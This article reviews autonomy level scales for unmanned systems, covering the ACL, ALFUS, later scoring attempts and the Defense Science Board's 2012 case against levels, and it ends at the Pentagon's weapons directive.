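# Autonomy level scales for drones, military robots and surgical robots

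## The idea of autonomy levels and the US Air Force scale for drones

An autonomy level scale ranks machines by how much they do without a person, and a machine's rank is its level of autonomy. The most familiar scale grades cars from 0 to 5, but drones, military ground robots and surgical robots have their own. Governments and companies have used these scales to plan purchases and to argue about rules. The scales differ in what a machine must do to reach a given level, which causes much of the confusion about levels.

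The idea of autonomy levels dates to 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. They were studying teleoperation, a person's direct control of a machine from a distance, for undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does all the planning and gives the computer a finished instruction. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person steps in. From levels 7 to 9 the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ only in what it reports afterwards. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

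Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks systems by whether the human or the computer generates the options, selects one, approves it and carries it out. The difficulty of the task does not affect the ranking, so a thermostat, which switches the heating on without anyone's approval, ranks far above a chess program that recommends moves.

Around 2000, the buyers of military drones also wanted a number, in their case to tell how far the technology had advanced. The Pentagon had spent over $3 billion on drones in the 1990s and planned to quadruple its fleet of about 90 by 2010, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002). (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle.) The National Academies' *Review of ONR's Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles Program* (2000) describes the Navy's long-term hope for combat drones that would take human guidance only from the highest level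 of command, with software handling takeoff, unexpected events and the return flight. This was well beyond what existing drones could do, and there was no agreed way to measure progress from a drone piloted from the ground to one like that. In 2000 a Pentagon technology programme, the Fixed Wing Vehicle Initiative, needed a metric, and the Air Force Research Laboratory supplied the Autonomous Control Levels (ACL).

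### How Clough arrived at the scale

Bruce Clough, who led the laboratory's work on control automation, described how the scale came about in a 2002 paper, "Metrics, Schmetrics! How the Heck Do You Determine a UAV's Autonomy Anyway?" People kept asking his group how autonomous a given drone was. The group dismissed the question as hopelessly subjective until it received orders to produce a national metric.

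Clough began by distinguishing automatic systems, which do exactly what they are programmed to do, from autonomous ones, which have choices to make. In his example, an autopilot is automatic because it holds a course that a person has chosen, while a guidance system that picks the course and then holds it is autonomous. This distinction isn't clear-cut, because software that picks a course is also doing what it was programmed to do. It works better to distinguish choices made on board during the flight from those made on the ground beforehand.

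He also distinguished autonomy from intelligence. A buyer wants an aircraft that does its job without help, and its software needs to be only as intelligent as the job requires. Clough (2002), in *UAV Swarming*, pointed out that autonomous systems have existed for millions of years as animals and plants, and that ants run a colony's logistics with only about a million neurons each.

Before settling on a metric, he reviewed those that others had proposed. Draper Laboratory, an engineering research organisation in Massachusetts, had placed robots in a space with three axes: control of movement, task planning and situational awareness. Roboticists at Los Alamos had used mobility, acquisition and protection, which are roughly what a robot needs to survive. The Air Force adopted neither scheme. One difficulty with both is that three coordinates don't give a machine the single rank the Pentagon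 had ordered.

The laboratory found a solution in human-factors research, the study of how people perform with machines. It was designing software to replace people, so "why not look at the human effectiveness community for metrics?" Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* reprints this question and its answer, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act). John Boyd, an Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, had developed the loop as a model of decision-making in combat. A pilot takes in the situation, makes sense of it, picks a response and carries it out, then starts again.

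Clough based the ACL on a description of what a human pilot does and did not include Sheridan and Verplank's question of who has to approve. Clough (2002), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, described a progression in the person's role from pilot to operator to supervisor and finally to mere customer. But the ACL has no column for consent, and it covers supervision only as an amount, in the upper rows of the "act" column.

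### The table

The ACL is a table with eleven rows and four columns, one column for each step of the OODA loop. The condensed version below uses "battlespace", the military word for the whole area where a fight takes place.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Remotely piloted vehicle | Flight sensors, nose camera | Data link to a remote pilot | Nothing on board | Remote pilot flies the aircraft |
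| 1. Execute preplanned mission | Preloaded mission data, navigation sensors | Self-tests before and after flight, status reports | Preprogrammed mission and abort plans | Stays miles from other aircraft |
| 2. Changeable mission | Sensors for the aircraft's own health | Detects faults in flight; any replanning happens off board | Runs preprogrammed or uploaded plans to suit mission and health | Carries out an assigned plan alone |
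| 3. Robust response to faults and events | Health history and models | Gauges the extent of a fault, compensates for most control failures | Compares its condition with the mission's needs, aborts if it falls short | As level 2 |
| 4. Fault- and event-adaptive vehicle | Data from friendly aircraft | Compensates for most failures and flight conditions | Replans its route on board when events require it | As level 3, within hundreds of yards of other aircraft |
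| 5. Multi-vehicle coordination | Own sensors detect other aircraft | Predicts failures, diagnoses the group's condition | Replans for predicted conditions, avoids collisions | Group carries out an assigned plan |
| 6. Multi-vehicle cooperation | Long-range sensing on board | Works from group goals, estimates the enemy's location | Group plans its routes together | Group reaches a tactical goal with minimal supervision |
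| 7. Battlespace knowledge | Limited history and prediction of the battle | Estimates the enemy's path | Each aircraft plans its own tasks | As level 6 |
| 8. Battlespace cognizance | Infers the intent of friend and foe nearby | Infers enemy tactics | Group plans tactics, picks targets of opportunity | Group reaches a strategic goal with minimal supervision |
| 9. Battlespace swarm cognizance | Infers intent in a complex battle | Infers enemy strategy | Each aircraft sets its own tactical goals | Group reaches a strategic goal with no supervision |
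| 10. Fully autonomous | Awareness of everything in the battlespace | Coordinates as necessary | Total independence | Needs little guidance |

The Pentagon's roadmaps used an earlier wording with only one phrase per level. The levels are "remotely guided" (1), real-time health diagnosis (2), adapting to failures and flight conditions (3), onboard route replanning (4), group coordination (5), group tactical replanning (6), group tactical goals (7), distributed control (8), group strategic goals (9) and "fully autonomous swarms" (10).

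The two versions agree fairly well in the middle but differ at both ends. A remotely piloted drone is level 1 in the short wording but level 0 in Clough's table, where level 1 is an aircraft that flies a preloaded mission. At the top, the short wording requires a swarm, while Clough's level 10 can be a single aircraft or a group, depending on the job. Anyone quoting an ACL number from this period therefore needs to know which version it came from.

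### Grading Global Hawk

Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance drone, is a good test case because the Office of the Secretary of Defense both described its fault handling in 2002 and gave it a rating. Its onboard systems could identify, isolate and compensate for a wide range of failures, from a lost data link to a lost flight computer. The right response depended on the phase of flight, because losing a computer during the takeoff roll is a different problem from losing one in cruise, so engineers wrote a decision tree in advance for each possible failure in each part of the mission.

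The aircraft is at level 2 in the "observe" column because it has sensors for its own health but is not described as detecting other aircraft or learning about them from allies. It rates higher in the "orient" column, where it meets the level 3 requirement to isolate a fault and compensate for it. A generous reading could put it at level 4.

Clough's own distinction starts to matter in the "decide" column. Running a preprogrammed plan in response to a fault matches the level 2 entry almost word for word. Level 3 requires the aircraft to weigh its condition against the needs of the mission. Global Hawk's behaviour fits that too, in a sense, but engineers did the weighing on the ground and stored the answers. A grader would therefore choose level 3 based on the aircraft's behaviour, but level 2 based on where the choice was made. The "act" column has the same entry for both levels, so it can't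 be used to choose between them.

The exercise agrees with the official rating of "Level 2-3", but it also shows how imprecise that rating is, because the table has no rule for combining its columns. Taking the lowest score gives 2, and taking the highest gives 3 or even 4. An average would hide what an engineer might want to know, which is that the aircraft handles its own faults much better than it perceives its surroundings. The four columns have the same problem as the three axes.

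Elsewhere, in a passage on costs, the same roadmap describes Global Hawk as a drone that can operate "completely autonomously" from takeoff through landing, despite rating it only 2 or 3 out of 10 for autonomy. Both descriptions are defensible because they use different meanings of autonomy. The first means that nobody touches the controls, while the second refers to a list of abilities, most of which Global Hawk lacked. Still, readers could find the two descriptions contradictory.

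### Is a group more autonomous than a single aircraft?

Levels up to 4 in the table describe how a single aircraft manages itself, and levels 5 to 9 describe groups. Putting both on one scale makes sense only if coordinating several aircraft takes a higher degree of the same quality that a lone aircraft needs to handle a broken sensor. One reason to think so is that an aircraft that cannot replan its own route will not be much use in a group that replans together. The Pentagon's planners also expected the abilities to accumulate. In the 2002 roadmap, the next generation of combat drones keeps all the fault management of the previous one and adds cooperation.

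Clough's work on swarms is the best evidence that an aircraft can have a high-level ability in one column and fail a lower level in another. He informally defined swarming as getting "a bunch of small cheap dumb things" to do the job of an expensive smart one. The members react to what they sense nearby, without plans or a model of the world, and the group's behaviour emerges from their interactions. He said formation flight needs four rules: follow the leader, fly off either wing, hold altitude, and don't crash into your neighbours. Aircraft built this way could fly close together, a level 5 ability in the "act" column, even if they could not diagnose a fault and so failed level 2 in the "orient" column.

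In a real example from October 2016, the Pentagon released 103 Perdix drones, each small enough to hold in one hand, from three fighter jets over California. The drones flew as a group with no leader, but it would be hard to argue that any one of them managed its own failures better than Global Hawk.

Most of the scale's upper rows can be read as describing teams rather than swarms. Clough himself distinguishes groups that plan deliberately from groups whose order emerges. This reading does not fit the short wording, whose top level is "fully autonomous swarms", and it is hard to reconcile with the title of Clough's own level 9. By his definition, a swarm needs very little capability in each member, but the top of the scale requires aircraft that infer an enemy's strategy.

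The levels are better read as the order in which Air Force engineers expected to develop these capabilities, with fault handling first and cooperation afterwards. Numbering them this way is reasonable, but it does not mean that an aircraft at level 6 is twice as autonomous as one at level 3, or even more autonomous in every respect.

### What the Pentagon did with the numbers

The published edition of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap* (2002) describes the ten levels in a figure caption as "a standard for measuring progress". The chart plots aircraft against a time axis from 1955 to 2025, rising from the Pioneer and Predator drones through Global Hawk to aircraft that did not yet exist.

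According to the text, the Air Force and the Navy were each developing an unmanned combat air vehicle (UCAV) with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and both were to demonstrate "at least Level 6". The Unmanned Combat Armed Rotorcraft (UCAR), an Army helicopter that would turn general orders into a detailed mission and hunt targets jointly with other machines, was to reach "Level 8-9". DARPA and the Army planned to demonstrate the joint hunting in 2007 and 2008. UCAR would thus be five or six levels above Global Hawk after about six years.

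By 2005 the directors of the armed services' research laboratories had adopted the scale, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005), which describes the levels as layered like an onion. The roadmap's new chart groups Global Hawk with three other drones, the Army's Shadow and ER/MP and the Navy's Fire Scout. It replaces the two combat drones with a goal for J-UCAS, the programme that had merged them, and also shows UCAR as a goal.

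That chart places Predator beside level 2, which is strange. On the previous page, the roadmap uses Predator as an example of flight with a pilot in the loop and Global Hawk as an example of the opposite approach, autonomy. Yet Global Hawk's 2002 rating was 2 to 3, so the sharpest practical difference between the two aircraft, whether somebody is flying them, amounts to at most one level on the scale.

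The Pentagon used the ACL to forecast, but in procurement it bound programme managers to goals that could be measured. The memorandum at the front of the 2002 edition calls the document "directive in nature" and refers to 49 goals. Ten of them had priority, each with a responsible office and a due date. One was to bring the accident rate of larger drones below 20 per 100,000 flight hours by fiscal year 2009. Another required a common data link on all tactical and larger drones by fiscal year 2006. None of the ten sets an autonomy level, and neither do the nine broad goals of 2005.

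### The forecasts from 2026

The Pentagon later cancelled the two programmes with the most ambitious ratings. The Army withdrew its funding from UCAR, a helicopter rated 8 to 9, at the end of 2004, before any had been built. J-UCAS ended in 2006.

The level 6 forecast was more accurate than that suggests. In February 2005 two X-45As, the Air Force's experimental combat drones, were on patrol when they were alerted to a simulated target. Together they determined which of them had the better position, weapons and fuel for the attack, which is close to Clough's description of cooperation. A person on the ground then authorised the strike. Such approval before action is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the ACL has no category for it.

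The demonstrations did not lead to fleets of combat drones, though. In 2002, the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the military would probably be operating combat-capable drones the size of an F-16 by 2012. The Navy's X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refuelled in the air in 2015. These feats were impressive, but each involved a single aircraft, and the Navy then decided to buy a tanker drone instead of a combat drone. The Air Force's nearest successors to the UCAV, two designs meant to accompany crewed fighters, first flew in 2025. The 2002 chart ended in that year, and its top level was the fully autonomous swarm.

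The reasoning behind the forecasts has held up only in part. The 2002 planners wrote that progress up the levels would "hinge on" faster commercial processors, and they expected chips running at a terahertz, or a thousand gigahertz, between 2015 and 2020. Clock speeds stalled at a few gigahertz, but computing power kept growing through chips that do many things at once, and small drones now carry more of it than the planners' aircraft ever did. UCAR and J-UCAS ended because the services changed their minds about what to buy, not because of processors, and a trend line of levels against years cannot show such decisions.

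The scale also did not become the common language its sponsors wanted. Twenty years later, *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, argued that the Air Force "needs an autonomy framework" covering both unmanned aircraft and autonomy levels, which is roughly what the ACL was meant to be.

In the mid-2000s, NASA engineers were planning high-altitude, long-endurance drones for science that might circle for days and sample the atmosphere. They had already concluded by then that the ACL had too many levels for such missions, with distinctions too fine to be useful, and cut it to six, from remote control through full autonomy to collaborative operations. About half the rows in the table refer to enemies, targets or tactical goals, which a research aircraft flying alone doesn't have. The engineers kept collaboration at the top, one step above "fully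 autonomous", which is odd unless collaboration and autonomy are different qualities.

Other agencies, including the Army Science Board, had meanwhile been writing their own scales. A government working group met under NIST, the US standards institute, to seek a consistent approach for the whole government. It listed the ACL among existing efforts and developed a framework called ALFUS. Nine years later, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Pentagon's advisers on the Defense Science Board recommended abandoning autonomy levels.

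## The NIST framework for unmanned systems

The working group on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) first met at NIST on 18 July 2003. Officials from the armed services and the departments of energy, transportation and commerce presented the scales their agencies already had, including the ACL. They wanted a single scale that would suit every unmanned system. The group later defined an unmanned system as a powered machine with no operator aboard that acts on the physical world to carry out assigned tasks. This definition covers ground robots, boats and submarines as well as drones, but excludes missiles.

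The participants disagreed about what autonomy meant. *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) lists the definitions proposed at the meeting, from "having free will" to running the OODA loop without human help. Some participants preferred named modes of operation to numbered levels, because numbers suggest equal steps. Others replied that soldiers relate better to numbers, and the group chose a scale up to 10. They had little time to argue, because the Army needed definitions by October for Future Combat Systems, its programme for a new family of crewed vehicles and robots.

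### Why three axes

The group agreed that a washing machine should not get a high level. It finishes its cycle without anyone's help, so, like the thermostat on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it would rank near the top if only human involvement counted. The group decided to score machines on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence, meaning how little a system relies on its operator. A washing machine scores high for independence and close to zero for the other two. Together, the three axes describe a machine's contextual autonomous capability, meaning which missions it can perform, in which environments, and with how little human involvement.

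The group then partly undid this by changing its terminology. At first it used "level of autonomy" for all three axes together. Huang, Messina and Albus's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) follows the more common convention of using the phrase for human independence alone. NIST's terminology volume, *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), treats "level of autonomy" and "human independence" as equivalent. By that definition a washing machine has a high level of autonomy, although the 2007 volume still uses it as an example of a machine that does not. The definition is workable as long as everyone who quotes the level also quotes the two complexity scores.

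### Measuring independence

The human-independence axis has several metrics:

- the share of mission time during which a person interacts with the machine
- the share of the plan that a person prepared in advance
- the level at which the person gives orders, from moving individual actuators, through routes and tactical goals, up to assigning a whole mission
- how far the machine can decide what to communicate and to whom
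- the operator's workload

Sheridan and Verplank's levels appear only as a candidate for a further metric, "robotic independence", which the group meant to investigate.

The same machine can score well on one metric and badly on another. Global Hawk does well on interaction time but badly on planning, because people write its plans in advance. The ACL could not record that difference. Workload is harder to score, and Huang and colleagues wondered whether to count the operator's screens, the mouse clicks per task or the time the operator could safely look away.

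The group summarised the scale in five bands for managers who wanted something shorter than a list of metrics. The columns are independent, so a machine can be in a high band in one column and a low band in another.

| Band | Person's part | Interaction time | Mission | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 10 | Almost none | Approaching zero | Joint missions by teams of teams, planned in real time | Extreme risk and uncertainty, least margin for error |
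| High | Sets strategic goals, receives reports | 6–35% | Team missions | Highly dynamic, complex, adversarial |
| Middle | Sets tactical goals, approves decisions | 36–65% | Tasks for one vehicle | Dynamic but simple |
| Low | Makes decisions, supplies waypoints | 66–95% | Tasks for one subsystem | Static and simple |
| Level 0 | Remote control | No figure | Simplest tasks | Static and simple |

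Interaction time is easy to measure, but it does not distinguish important interactions from trivial ones. If an operator spends two minutes of an hour-long flight deciding whether to approve a strike, that interaction takes up about 3% of the mission, so the drone would rate close to level 10 on interaction time alone.

### Measuring the environment

The group's main idea for environments was the "solution ratio", the number of moves a robot could make divided by the number that would be correct for its task. In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move is acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If a robot can head in eight directions and obstacles block six of them, the ratio is 4. If no move is correct, the ratio is infinite. A disabled robot can make no moves, so its ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

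The ratio doesn't measure how hard it is to carry out the correct move. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, like the open field. The group therefore added a difficulty rating, under which a bridge only 5% wider than the robot counts as "highly restrictive". But this makes the score depend on the robot as well as the place. A large robot can cross a ditch that would trap a small one, but it may be too wide for a bridge that the small one can use.

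The group also gave no rule for converting the solution ratio, which runs from 1 to infinity, into a score out of 10. Its summary of the bands inverts the fraction, so a low ratio there means a hard environment. The solution ratio helps explain why rubble is harder than a field, but an evaluator could not have used it as it stood.

### Scoring a mission

To score a mission, an evaluator splits it into tasks, then into smaller tasks until each is simple enough to judge. The evaluator scores each of the smallest tasks on every relevant metric and takes a weighted average of the scores. The evaluator then combines these results in the same way to score the larger tasks, and continues until the whole mission has a score for each axis.

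Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that reconnoitres a route. One of its smallest tasks is to move to a standoff position, a place at a safe distance. The task scores 6 on one mission-complexity metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

The framework's formula divides by the number of metrics. A weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, which here gives 15.6 / 2.2, or about 7.1. Under the framework's formula, a task that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Repeating the calculation at each level of the mission could inflate the score further.

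The NIST framework explicitly leaves open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total. In the meantime, it allows evaluators to use only two weights, 0 for an irrelevant metric and 1 otherwise. The framework's own example breaks this interim rule, under which the task would score exactly 7. Because the weighting is unsettled, two evaluators who agreed on every observation could still report different levels.

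They also accepted that averaging is sometimes wrong. A robot that perceives its surroundings poorly cannot carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its tactical software, so the lower of the two scores is a better guide than the average. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, a set of slides by Huang, weighs ways of combining the metrics for mission complexity. Adding them up is simple, but a fairly good score of 7 could hide very poor response times. Taking the lowest score gives more assurance but could make systems expensive to develop, since one weak metric would lower the whole rating.

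Huang's third option was to sort the metrics into the four steps of the OODA loop, add them up within each step and take the lowest of the four results. The proposal ends with a question mark on the slide. Taking the lowest result would also have determined Global Hawk's level on the ACL.

### What a single number hides

The group also considered combining the three axes. Huang and colleagues give three profiles, each with scores that add up to 15. The last two columns below show the results of multiplying the scores or taking the lowest one instead.

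| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 80 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 | 84 | 2 |

The middle profile might belong to a robot that does a simple inspection job in a cluttered place with almost no human help. The bottom one might belong to a team of robots doing complicated work in a tidy warehouse. A buyer who needs one could not use the other, yet their sums are equal. Multiplying the scores puts the balanced machine well ahead, but the framework gives no guidance on whether a balanced profile should score higher. Most of the group thought a single index was too simple, and they greyed it out in their diagram of the framework.

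Even so, an appendix to the 2007 volume sketches a way to produce an overall level. Each axis gets a score from 0 to 3, and the scores are added to give a level from 1 to 9. A machine that scores 3 for independence and 0 on the other axes reaches level 3, as does a machine that scores 1 on each. A washing machine could therefore get the same level as a ground robot that does simple work under close supervision. Huang and colleagues labelled the scheme a hypothesis, but *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019), a research paper that considers military missions, presents it as the way to obtain an overall ALFUS level.

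Using human independence alone raises a different problem. The group asked whether an ant and a robot have the same level of autonomy if both are fully autonomous. On a universal scale they could, and the difference between them would show up in their complexity scores. The alternative was to rate machines only against others of their kind, but then somebody has to decide on the kinds. The group asked whether a ground robot should score lower because it cannot fly, and whether fixed-wing drones and helicopters need separate categories. It settled neither question and conceded that comparisons between programmes might not be feasible, even though the framework was meant to give the whole government a common measure.

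### Future Combat Systems and the standards

NIST called Future Combat Systems the working group's "first client". The programme had the largest collection of military robots then in development, and its engineers were writing requirements. Its lead contractors defined five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. At each higher level, the machine takes over more of the sensing, planning, deciding and acting from the person.

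All five levels are on the human-independence axis, so the framework's first client used only one of its three axes. This was probably sensible, because a contract can specify whether the soldier or the robot plans the route, but could hardly require an environmental complexity of 6, which nobody had defined. The levels never had a full trial, because the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, largely over its crewed vehicles, and most of the planned robots never entered service.

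The framework's definitions were adopted more widely than its scores. NIST names three documents from ASTM, a standards organisation, that adopted or drew heavily on the ALFUS terminology, covering search-and-rescue robots, unmanned aircraft and undersea vehicles. ASTM later revised the search-and-rescue terminology, which remains in use for response robots, and withdrew the undersea guide. A Defense Department safety guide for buyers of unmanned systems also cited the ALFUS terms in 2007. A document can cite a definition of autonomy without requiring anyone to measure it, so these documents are evidence of a shared vocabulary but not of a working scale.

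In January 2008 the group moved to SAE, the engineering society that later published the 0-to-5 scale for cars, and became its committee on performance measures for unmanned systems. The committee's work led to *SAE ARP6128*, a recommended practice that draws on both ALFUS volumes and is still current. It covers terminology but gives no scoring method. NIST no longer updates its page, *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* (2010).

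### Attempts to make scoring practical

Applying ALFUS in full required breaking down every mission and testing the machine in every relevant environment. Durst, Gray and Trentini (2013), in *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level*, objected to the amount of field testing, especially because the result applied only to one mission in one setting. They proposed testing a machine's components instead and calling the result its "non-contextual autonomy potential". They first developed the idea for ground vehicles in 2011 and published the general version a year after the Defense Science Board recommended abandoning levels altogether.

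The method divides a machine into four layers: perception, modelling, planning and execution. *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Hertel, Donald and colleagues, 2021) explains the resulting levels with drones. A drone at level 0 has sensors, but a person does all the flying. At level 1 it builds a model from its data, for example by detecting objects. At level 2 it also plans routes but needs a person to choose one. At level 3 it carries out its plan without help.

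Hertel and colleagues graded seven small commercial drones from their specifications. Three were at level 0, one at level 1 and three at level 3. One of the level 3 drones qualified by mapping its surroundings, avoiding obstacles and landing itself. Global Hawk had reached only 2 to 3 out of 10 on the ACL. Both scales describe their top level as full autonomy, but the newer one has far lower requirements.

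The method combines the autonomy level with a score for the quality of the components. The original version added the two together. Hertel and colleagues calculated the component score from ten features, including flight time, weight, camera resolution and number of sensors, and tried five ways of combining them. One drone ranked first every time, but another ranked anywhere from second to seventh when every feature was weighted equally, depending on how the researchers converted metres, grams and minutes to a common scale.

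The researchers preferred to multiply the features, each raised to the power of its weight, because switching from metres to feet then leaves the ranking unchanged. This solves the problem of units, but the score still includes flight time, which isn't a measure of autonomy. With equal weights, this method ranked two of the drones that needed a pilot for everything second and third on components. The researchers therefore plotted level and component quality on separate axes, which is more informative than adding them. They then combined the two into a single number again by measuring each drone's distance from the origin.

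Durst, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems*, reintroduced the mission with a measure that predicts how well a machine could perform a given mission at a given level of autonomy. They compared its prediction with field tests of a drone tracking a target. Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments*, objected that this measure gives a machine's maximum potential, not its actual performance. With Army funding, they returned to the three ALFUS axes and tested the same seven drone models that Hertel and colleagues had graded.

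The drones flew figures of eight to test endurance, passed through corridors, doorways and windows, inspected a room, and took off and landed on sloping ground and near obstructions. Donald and colleagues combined the measurements using fuzzy logic, which allows a value to belong partly to two categories, so that a room can be somewhat dark and somewhat bright. Rules turn the categories into ratings, such as "very good" for a complex mission in a complex environment. The software then averages the ratings into a score from 0 to 1, dividing by the sum of the weights, a step that was wrongly left out of the ALFUS example.

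The experiment showed that a team could produce ALFUS-style scores from real flights, but the data had a serious gap. The researchers had no measurements of human independence, so they set it to its lowest value, full teleoperation, for every drone in every test. The scores therefore vary only with the task, the surroundings and how well the drone performed. A nimble drone with a good pilot would score well even if it could do nothing by itself. The project's own *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022) does include a human-independence score, with 0 for systems that cannot operate independently.

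The overall ranking is also flawed, because the formula in effect rewarded the winner for missing tests. The drone with the highest combined score, 0.95, had results for only two of the six tests, takeoff and landing. Another drone scored a perfect 1.0 on both of those and on both navigation tests, but finished fourth with 0.85 because it had also taken the endurance and room-inspection tests and done less well on them. A buyer would learn more from the separate results than from the combined score, and the ALFUS group had reached the same conclusion about single numbers in 2007.

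*A-UGV Capabilities*, by Bostelman and Messina, recommends levels only for industrial ground vehicles, which it divides into automatic, automated and autonomous. Messina also co-wrote ALFUS. Covering only one kind of vehicle avoids most of the problem with ants.

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) addresses a case that none of these methods covers, in which someone must judge an unfamiliar machine's level of autonomy from its behavior. Designers can specify a level during development, but a person who needs to interact with the machine or stop it may not have access to the specification. In the paper, a higher level means less need for a human, the meaning the ALFUS group settled on in 2007.

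## The case against levels, and what weapon and drone rules use

In July 2012, a Defense Science Board task force advised abandoning autonomy levels. It had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of them and had seen the armed services, and even groups within a single service, spend heavily on competing definitions.

The task force thought the military made too little use of proven autonomous features such as automatic takeoff and landing. It believed this was partly because commanders feared machines acting beyond anyone's control, and that talk of levels encouraged that fear.

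### The objections, and which scales they reach

The task force's main objection was that levels describe the computer, when results depend on how well the computer and its operator work together. The objection applies to the ACL, which lists only what the aircraft can do. ALFUS does somewhat better because it accounts for the operator's time and workload, but a drone can need very little help and still be confusing to supervise.

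The task force also objected that levels imply discrete steps, whereas autonomy is a continuum from a person making every decision to a person only supervising. This objection applies to the ACL but not to most ALFUS metrics, which can take intermediate values. It is weak in either case, because wind speed is also a continuum and sailors still find the thirteen steps of the Beaufort scale useful.

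A stronger objection is that a vehicle doesn't operate at one level for a whole mission. A drone can hold its course unaided while one person works the camera and another decides whether to strike. An hour later, a pilot may land it by hand. A scale that assigns the vehicle a single level cannot record this. ALFUS can record it in the scores for separate tasks, but not in the averages of those scores.

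The task force thought planners had misread Thomas Sheridan's levels. The levels were a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment, but planners had treated them as increasingly difficult steps, each with its own milestone. This account doesn't fit the history of the ACL or ALFUS well, since neither grew out of Sheridan's levels. The complaint about milestones does apply to the ACL, which the Pentagon used as a forecast.

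The most serious charge, from the Defense Science Board, was that engineers who aim for a level build the functions on its list and neglect the displays and recovery tools that operators need. This produces a brittle system, which works in expected conditions but needs extra people when anything else happens. The same could happen with any scale that a buyer uses as a target, including one with three axes.

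The evidence for this charge is thinner. The task force found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single drone combat air patrol. Predator's extra data had required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. These figures show that an unmanned aircraft can need many people, but they do not show that levels caused this. Predator first flew in 1994, several years before the ACL existed. The task force linked the staffing to a rise in demand from an expected 20 continuous patrols to 85.

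### The proposed replacement

In place of levels, the task force offered a "candidate" framework for examining a design from three views. The first is by rank, because a vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions, and software could help each of them. The second is by time, because the best division of work may change between the start, middle and end of a mission. For example, the task force thought that automating Predator's takeoffs and landings could save 30% of its operating costs. A single rating for the whole flight would not show that gain.

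The third view consists of five trade-offs that designers make whether or not they notice them.

| Trade-off | What a designer balances | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | The system sticks to a plan that no longer fits |
| Impact | Central against distributed control | Coordination takes too many people |
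| Perspectives | Local against global views | Data overload slows decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | People and machines stop working together well |

The small drones that soldiers carried show how the framework was supposed to help. Two people often operated one drone, one flying it and the other watching the video. The task force pointed out that existing software could plan the search and alert the operator to objects of interest, so one person could run several drones part-time. An autonomy level would record that the drone had improved, while the framework would also show whose work had changed and whether the crew could shrink.

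But the framework gives a buyer nothing to measure, because it lists good questions without saying what answers are good enough. It was also unfinished. The task force called it a point of departure and expected the Pentagon to refine it. One list in the report swaps the explanations that the report's table gives for "impact" and "perspectives".

There is little sign that programmes adopted the framework. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) repeated its three views as background to the Pentagon's research plans. This shows that research managers knew of the framework, but not that anyone used it to design or buy a vehicle.

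### Separating the meanings of autonomy

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, argued that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the human's command relationship to the machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision it automates.

The command relationship depends on whether the machine waits for a person's approval, acts while a person can stop it, or acts with no one able to intervene. Complexity ranges from a simple mechanical trigger to software that its users may struggle to predict. The type of decision matters because it separates a landmine, which can kill someone, from a toaster, though both are simple and act without further approval.

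The ALFUS axes largely overlap with Scharre's dimensions. Human independence resembles the command relationship, and a robot that handles complex missions usually needs complex software. But ALFUS has no axis for the type of decision, which is Scharre's third dimension and the one that matters most for a rule about weapons. A robot could score the same for choosing a route as for choosing a target, if the two tasks were equally complicated and it needed equally little human help with each.

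The best reply to these critics is that buyers and regulators need a short common vocabulary. A contracting officer cannot write three views and five trade-offs into one line of a requirement, and two aviation authorities cannot compare their rules if they describe every drone from scratch. A coarse rank gives them a starting point. It can also include practical information, such as whether the operator must watch continuously or only be available.

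This reply works best for a rank that covers only one question about one function. For example, it is useful to know that a drone avoids other aircraft by itself but needs a person to monitor it, and a number can represent that. The reply doesn't work for the ACL, where a single number covers fault handling, teamwork and knowledge of the enemy.

### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The Department of Defense's binding policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), groups weapons by who selects the targets they engage instead of using a numbered scale. Better known as Directive 3000.09, it replaced a version issued in November 2012, four months after the task force's report.

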